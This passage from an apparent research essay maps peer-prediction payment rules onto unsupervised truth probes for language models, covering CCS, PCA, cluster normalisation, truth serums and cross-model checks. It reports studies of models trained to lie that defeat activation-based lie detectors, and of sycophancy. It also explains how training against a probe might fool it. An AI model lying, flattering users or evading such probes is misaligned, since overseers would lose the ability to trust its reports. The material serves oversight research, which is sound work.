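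*Did you lie* addresses this problem with better test cases. For most existing models trained to lie, there was too little evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning gave evidence of that belief. When models were prompted to lie, lie detectors worked better on the more capable ones. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie.

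## Which remedies carry over to probing

Some remedies for flawed payment rules also work on a fixed network, while others depend on people responding to pay. The table grades seven of them on the evidence so far.

| Remedy for payment rules | Counterpart in probing | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| **Subtract chance agreement** | subtract average activations | in part: it removes constant answers |
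| **Fix the labels with an outside fact** | check the sign on a few known answers | yes |
| **Condition on a known cue** | normalise similar contrast pairs separately | in part: it removes strong, simple cues |
| **Spot-check some answers** | train or choose probes with trusted labels | yes, as far as the labels are right |
| **Ask what others will answer** | separate truth from popular belief | not so far, and untested on activations |
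| **Use independent peers** | compare probes from different models | in part, but largely untested |
| **Change the pay** | use the score in training | not for a fixed model; in part during training |

### Subtracting chance agreement

Correlated agreement pays nothing for constant answers because it subtracts the matches that would happen anyway. Subtracting the average activations of the "yes" texts and the "no" texts has a similar purpose. To compare the two methods, we can treat the halves of a contrast pair as two graders. The pair gives one report of "yes" to the question if a probe classifies the "yes" text as true, and another if it classifies the "no" text as false.

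Suppose again that half of the proofs are correct, and that half are typed regardless of whether they are correct. Four different probes would then earn:

| What the probe tracks | Its two reports match | Correlated agreement | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing (it always reports "yes")** | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| **Whether the proof is correct** | 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Whether it is typed** | 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
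| **Correctness, but misreading 10% of texts** | 82% | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The probe for typing outputs "yes" twice for every typed proof and "no" twice for every handwritten one. Its outputs on different proofs match half the time, so its correlated agreement score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The determinant is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 × 0 = 0.25. A perfect probe for correctness gets the same scores, and one that makes a few mistakes scores lower.

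The subtraction can even make a probe for truth score lower than a probe for another property. If a share q of the questions has some property, a perfectly consistent probe for that property scores 2q(1 − q). When 90% of the proofs are correct, the probe for correctness scores 0.18, while the probe for typing still scores 0.5. The CCS loss at least gives these two probes the same score.

Researchers have already tried PCA, which is very close to correlated agreement. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the determinant for two yes-or-no reports is their covariance, and correlated agreement pays twice that. The formula for PCA also contains a covariance, so PCA also rewards agreement beyond chance, but it measures agreement on continuous scores instead of final answers. PCA still separated "Banana" from "Shed", as we would expect from the table.

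Scoring the final answers might still help with probes like Levinstein and Herrmann's, which gave almost constant answers even after the averages were subtracted. If a probe answers "yes" to 97% of questions, its correlated agreement score is only about 0.06, even if its two reports always match. None of the probing studies discussed here trained a probe on this score, so the idea is untested.

### A few known answers to fix the sign

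One reliable fact about the labels can stop graders from gaining by swapping "yes" and "no". With almost no changes, the same remedy can keep a probe's "yes" and "no" from being swapped.

The number of known answers a researcher needs depends on the probe's accuracy. If the probe is right 80% of the time with the correct sign, a researcher using one known answer will choose that sign 80% of the time, and one using the majority of nine will choose it 98% of the time. If the probe is right 55% of the time, the majority of nine gives the correct sign 62% of the time.

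If we know that more than half of the proofs are correct, the larger of the probe's two groups should be the correct proofs. This could also determine the sign, as it does for surrogate scoring rules. But Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was equally common. This helps the probe find truth, though it also means that group size no longer indicates which group is correct.

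Using a few known answers to fix a probe's sign doesn't change which feature the probe detects. If it separates typed proofs from handwritten ones, the known answers only determine which group is labeled "correct".

### Removing a known cue

Conditioned correlated agreement sorts questions by a known cue and subtracts chance agreement within each group. Its nearest counterpart in probing is *cluster normalisation*, which Laurito, Maiya and colleagues developed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. It works as follows:

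1. Record the activations for both halves of each contrast pair.
2. Average the two halves. Whatever flips between them, including truth, should cancel out, while whatever they share remains.
3. Sort the pairs into clusters with similar averages. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters itself.
4. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the "yes" texts from each of them and give them a standard spread. Do the same for the "no" texts.
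5. Train CCS or PCA on the results.

Film reviews that end in "Banana" or "Shed" show why this can work. Suppose that, along one direction in the activations, a true text adds 1 and a false text subtracts 1. In reviews ending in "Banana", the label "positive" also adds 3 and "negative" subtracts 3. In reviews ending in "Shed", these signs are reversed. If half of the reviews are favourable, the "positive" texts average zero over the whole dataset, so the ordinary subtraction changes nothing and the extra word still has a larger effect than truth.

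Within the "Banana" cluster, however, the "positive" texts average 3. Each is 4 if the review is favourable and 2 if it is not. Subtracting 3 leaves 1 or −1, depending only on whether the text is true.

Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They trained 50 probes for each setting and used cluster normalisation only during training, so the probes had to work on new reviews without it. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

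| | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random words added** | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| **Alice's opinion added** | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The gains are large except for PCA with Alice's opinion. But the problem was sometimes milder than Farquhar and colleagues had found. On Mistral-7B, only a few of the ordinary CCS probes followed Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also tried to reproduce the experiment in which Alice dislikes capitalism, but the probes were accurate with or without clusters on all three models they tested.

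In a later test, however, Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain on mathematics problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions. A possible reason is that the professor named a different number in each problem, whereas "banana" is the same word every time. The prompts that endorsed the first solution may therefore not have had similar enough averages to form a cluster.

This method doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance, which is an advantage over conditioned correlated agreement. But the cue has to be strong enough to shape the clusters, and something gradual, such as the length of an answer, may not form clusters. If the cue is correlated with truth, the method can also remove part of the truth signal the researcher is looking for. For example, if 90% of typed proofs are correct, subtracting the average of the typed cluster leaves little to mark its correct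 proofs as correct.

Other people's beliefs are harder still to remove. If people think a proof is correct, they would agree with the "yes" text and disagree with the "no" text. Their agreement flips between the two texts just as truth does, so step 2 preserves both and the clusters can't separate them.

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also found that clusters don't make a probe less sensitive to the prompt. They asked Mistral-7B to judge common claims, using either a plain prompt or one that first described a careful Professor Smith. CCS accuracy was 66% with the plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. With clusters, it was 65% and 76%.

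### Spot checks with trusted labels

Gao and colleagues showed that a few trusted grades can favour the relevant signal over an easy one, which no universal comparison of reports can guarantee. The counterpart for probing is to use some questions with known answers to train a probe or choose among several candidates.

Suppose a researcher knows whether each of ten randomly chosen proofs is correct and rejects any probe that gets one wrong. A probe for typing, which matches the truth half the time, would pass with probability 1/1,024. A probe for grader A's opinion, which is right about 80% of the proofs, would pass about 11% of the time, or 1% with twenty known answers. If a probe tracked something that agrees with the truth on 95% of questions, she would need 59 known answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one difference. A real truth probe also makes mistakes, so she would have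 to compare error rates instead of rejecting probes for a single error, which requires more known answers.

These numbers don't grow with the number of unlabelled questions. In a payment scheme, the share of proofs that the teaching assistant checks matters because it affects whether a grader bothers to read the rest. Checking doesn't change how a fixed network behaves, so 59 labels are as informative for a million unlabelled questions as for a thousand.

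The checks must come from someone who is right where the rival is wrong. If grader A marked the ten proofs, the probe for her opinion would pass every time. This is a bigger problem for probing than for peer grading. A teaching assistant with enough time can usually mark an essay correctly, but often nobody can reliably answer the questions we want to use probing for.

The checks must also resemble the questions that matter. A teacher picks essays to check at random, so students can't tell which ones to read carefully. Using labelled easy questions is more like having an assistant mark only the shortest essays. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes several studies in which probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others. Rewording and typing errors could also disrupt the probes, and models represented truth differently across tasks and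 prompts. Training on several varied datasets helped.

The same paper balances the training labels so that a probe can't succeed by looking only at the answer. Canavan and colleagues found that labelled easy questions sometimes helped, but not reliably. They also used correct labels for the hard questions, both as examples in a prompt and to train a probe, but only to estimate the best performance the other methods could reach.

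### Asking what others will say

The Bayesian truth serum asks people to predict each other's answers, which can reveal a minority that knows better than the crowd. The idea is appealing for language models because popular belief is one of the main things a probe might pick up from their activations instead of truth. So far, researchers have tried it on models' written answers, not on their activations.

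Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave yes-or-no questions to five open models with 4 to 235 billion weights. They sampled 25 answers from each model for each question, and had each model predict what percentage of language models would say "yes". They compared five ways of combining the answers, including choosing the surprisingly popular one.

No method was consistently better than a single answer. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, the accuracy of the surprisingly popular answer ranged from 1 percentage point below that of a single answer to 6 points above it, depending on the model. It was always within about 2 points of the majority vote. These figures come from only 100 questions, so they can't rule out a modest gain. On questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as guessing.

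On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. This counts less against the rule than it seems to, because the individual models got only 10% to 28% of these questions right, so reversing almost any of their answers would have worked.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues convincingly explain the lack of improvement. The rule depends on an informed minority that expects others to be wrong, and groups of models rarely contain one. When a single model answers 25 times, every answer comes from the same weights. The models were also much better at predicting each other's answers than at judging whether an answer was right.

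In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) calculate the predictions from how different models' answers are related, instead of asking for them. They prove that the surprisingly popular rule then gives the true answer no larger an average lead than majority voting does.

In the running example, the true answer gets an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 votes from the two graders. Majority voting compares this with the 1 vote expected by chance, a lead of 0.6. The surprisingly popular rule compares it with the 1.216 votes predicted from the graders' own answers, a lead of 0.384. Both rules still pick the same answer whenever the graders agree, so a smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes.

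The main version of the theorem also assumes that the models do at least as well as guessing and make unrelated mistakes. Under those conditions, the majority in a large group of reasonably accurate models is almost always right, so the surprisingly popular rule has little to correct. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about questions where most models share a misconception.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum as a training reward to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to adopt whatever view the user expresses. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Each response gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The researchers scored the responses against the whole group, without using the correct answer.

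Training reduced the share of test questions on which the model changed its answer when the user stated an opinion from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%, and training on correct answers gave similar results. But the same method made little difference to three of four other models on these questions. The fourth eventually gave the same answer to every question, so the researchers used correct answers to choose an earlier version of it.

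The predictions may not explain the truth serum's effect. Another rule, the Peer Truth Serum, uses no predictions. It rewards a response for matching another one, and rewards it more if the answer has been rare. It reduced the share of changed answers by 15 percentage points, compared with 19 for the truth serum. Rewarding only accurate predictions reduced it by 14 points, although that reward doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, and they ran each version only once.

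Their method also separates the model's usual answer from the user's opinion, but it doesn't separate truth from popular belief. If the model has learned a common misconception, most of the 64 responses will repeat it. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the reward would then preserve the mistake.

A version for probes could start from surveys, which measure what people believe even when nobody knows what is true. A researcher could sort questions by their most popular answer, then search within each group for a feature that behaves consistently. This proposal is untested. If people are right about 90% of the questions, truth hardly varies within each group, so subtracting the group's average would remove much of the variation in truth while leaving intact any irrelevant feature that splits each group in half.

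### Comparing probes from different models

The two halves of a contrast pair come from the same network, so comparing them can't provide the independent check that two graders can. Probes on two different models might provide a better check. A researcher could train the probes on the same questions without labels and keep the pair of probes whose answers agree most beyond chance.

This would remove features that only one of the models represents, but not cues in the questions themselves. Both models can detect whether a proof is typed, for example, so two probes for typing would again score 0.5 under correlated agreement. The proposal is untested, but related work gives some idea of how different the models would need to be.

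Two versions of one model are a poor choice. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied a probe trained with labels on the pretrained version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version. On statements about cities, it was 95.8% accurate, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on that version itself. The two versions evidently represent truth in much the same way, so they probably share many mistakes.

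*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) also relies on what models inherit from a shared base model. It scores the base model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, for truthfulness, then applies those scores to versions later trained to follow instructions or process images. Models from different families may have less in common internally, but they could still store the same misconception in different places.

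Checking one model's answers against another's works less well when the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Their errors were substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, especially in models trained to follow instructions.

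*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. These correlations aren't enough by themselves to conclude that the models share misconceptions, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half of the outcomes were 1, two forecasters who chose unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have errors that correlated at about 0.86.

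Shared training data is an obvious cause of shared mistakes, but it may not be the only one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. There was nothing to know, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35.

Shared mistakes would limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose several models each judge 80% of proofs correctly, and half of each model's mistakes come from one misconception that they all share. They would all misjudge the same 10% of proofs, so the majority could be right about at most 90%, however many models voted.

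That is still better than one model alone, and other studies also find benefits. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that the majority answer of several independently trained models can be a better guide than a model trained to score each step of the reasoning. It finds that this depends on the models' errors being unrelated. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model reads the first one's answer in a single pass. On three standard tests, the resulting signal detected mistakes better than measures of the first model's uncertainty did.

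The type of question may explain part of the disagreement between these results and those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. They regard yes-or-no questions as the most favourable case for combining answers. But two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, which in one respect makes these questions the least favourable case. Models can be wrong about an open mathematics problem in many different ways, so their agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct. Most probes answer yes-or-no questions, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence.

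Ai and colleagues propose a way to weight the answers of models that differ in accuracy. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the best weight for a model that is right with probability x on yes-or-no questions is ln(x/(1 − x)). A model that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. They estimate x without labels, from how the models' answers are related, and their method did better than majority voting in their tests. The same weighting could apply to probes, but models that shared a misconception would look more accurate than they were and get too much weight.

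### Paying a model through training

Paying a model has an effect only if a developer uses the score in training, and even then it works differently from paying people.

Mytsyk and colleagues used a training method that takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for its group, and divides by the group's spread. If half of the responses earn 1 and half earn 0, their rewards become 1 and −1. The result would be the same if the higher reward were 10. Multiplying every reward by the same number, the designer's simplest way to make effort worthwhile, therefore has no effect on training.

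Training can also get stuck on an uninformative answer. If all 64 responses say "true" and predict that everyone will, they all score zero under the truth serum. Graders in this position could notice that honest groups score higher and switch together. But the training method has nothing to reinforce when every response gets the same score, so the model doesn't change. Two of the runs ended with the model giving one answer to everything, and one of those had no reward for accurate predictions.

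Designers usually want the honest equilibrium to give rewards at least as high as any other, but this property didn't predict which rewards worked. The Peer Truth Serum reduced sycophancy considerably without it, while a randomised truth serum for small groups has it and left the share of changed answers almost the same. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that an honest answer has to get a higher reward than a sycophantic one in the same group, which happens when rarer answers are rewarded more. They also warn that the small-group rule scores each response against only two others, so its rewards are much noisier.

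A developer can also put a probe's output into the reward. Mytsyk and colleagues describe work by Papadatos and Freedman, who used a linear probe to find signs of sycophancy in a reward model's activations. They used the probe's output to penalise the reward model's scores, and sycophancy fell. This is probably the closest anyone has come to rewarding a model according to a probe.

Training could change what the probe reads without making the answers more honest. A second probe not used in training could check for this, but it might not be independent enough if it reads the same network. In Roger's tests, removing a single direction from the activations was enough to make CCS fail, so a change along one direction could mislead many probes at once.
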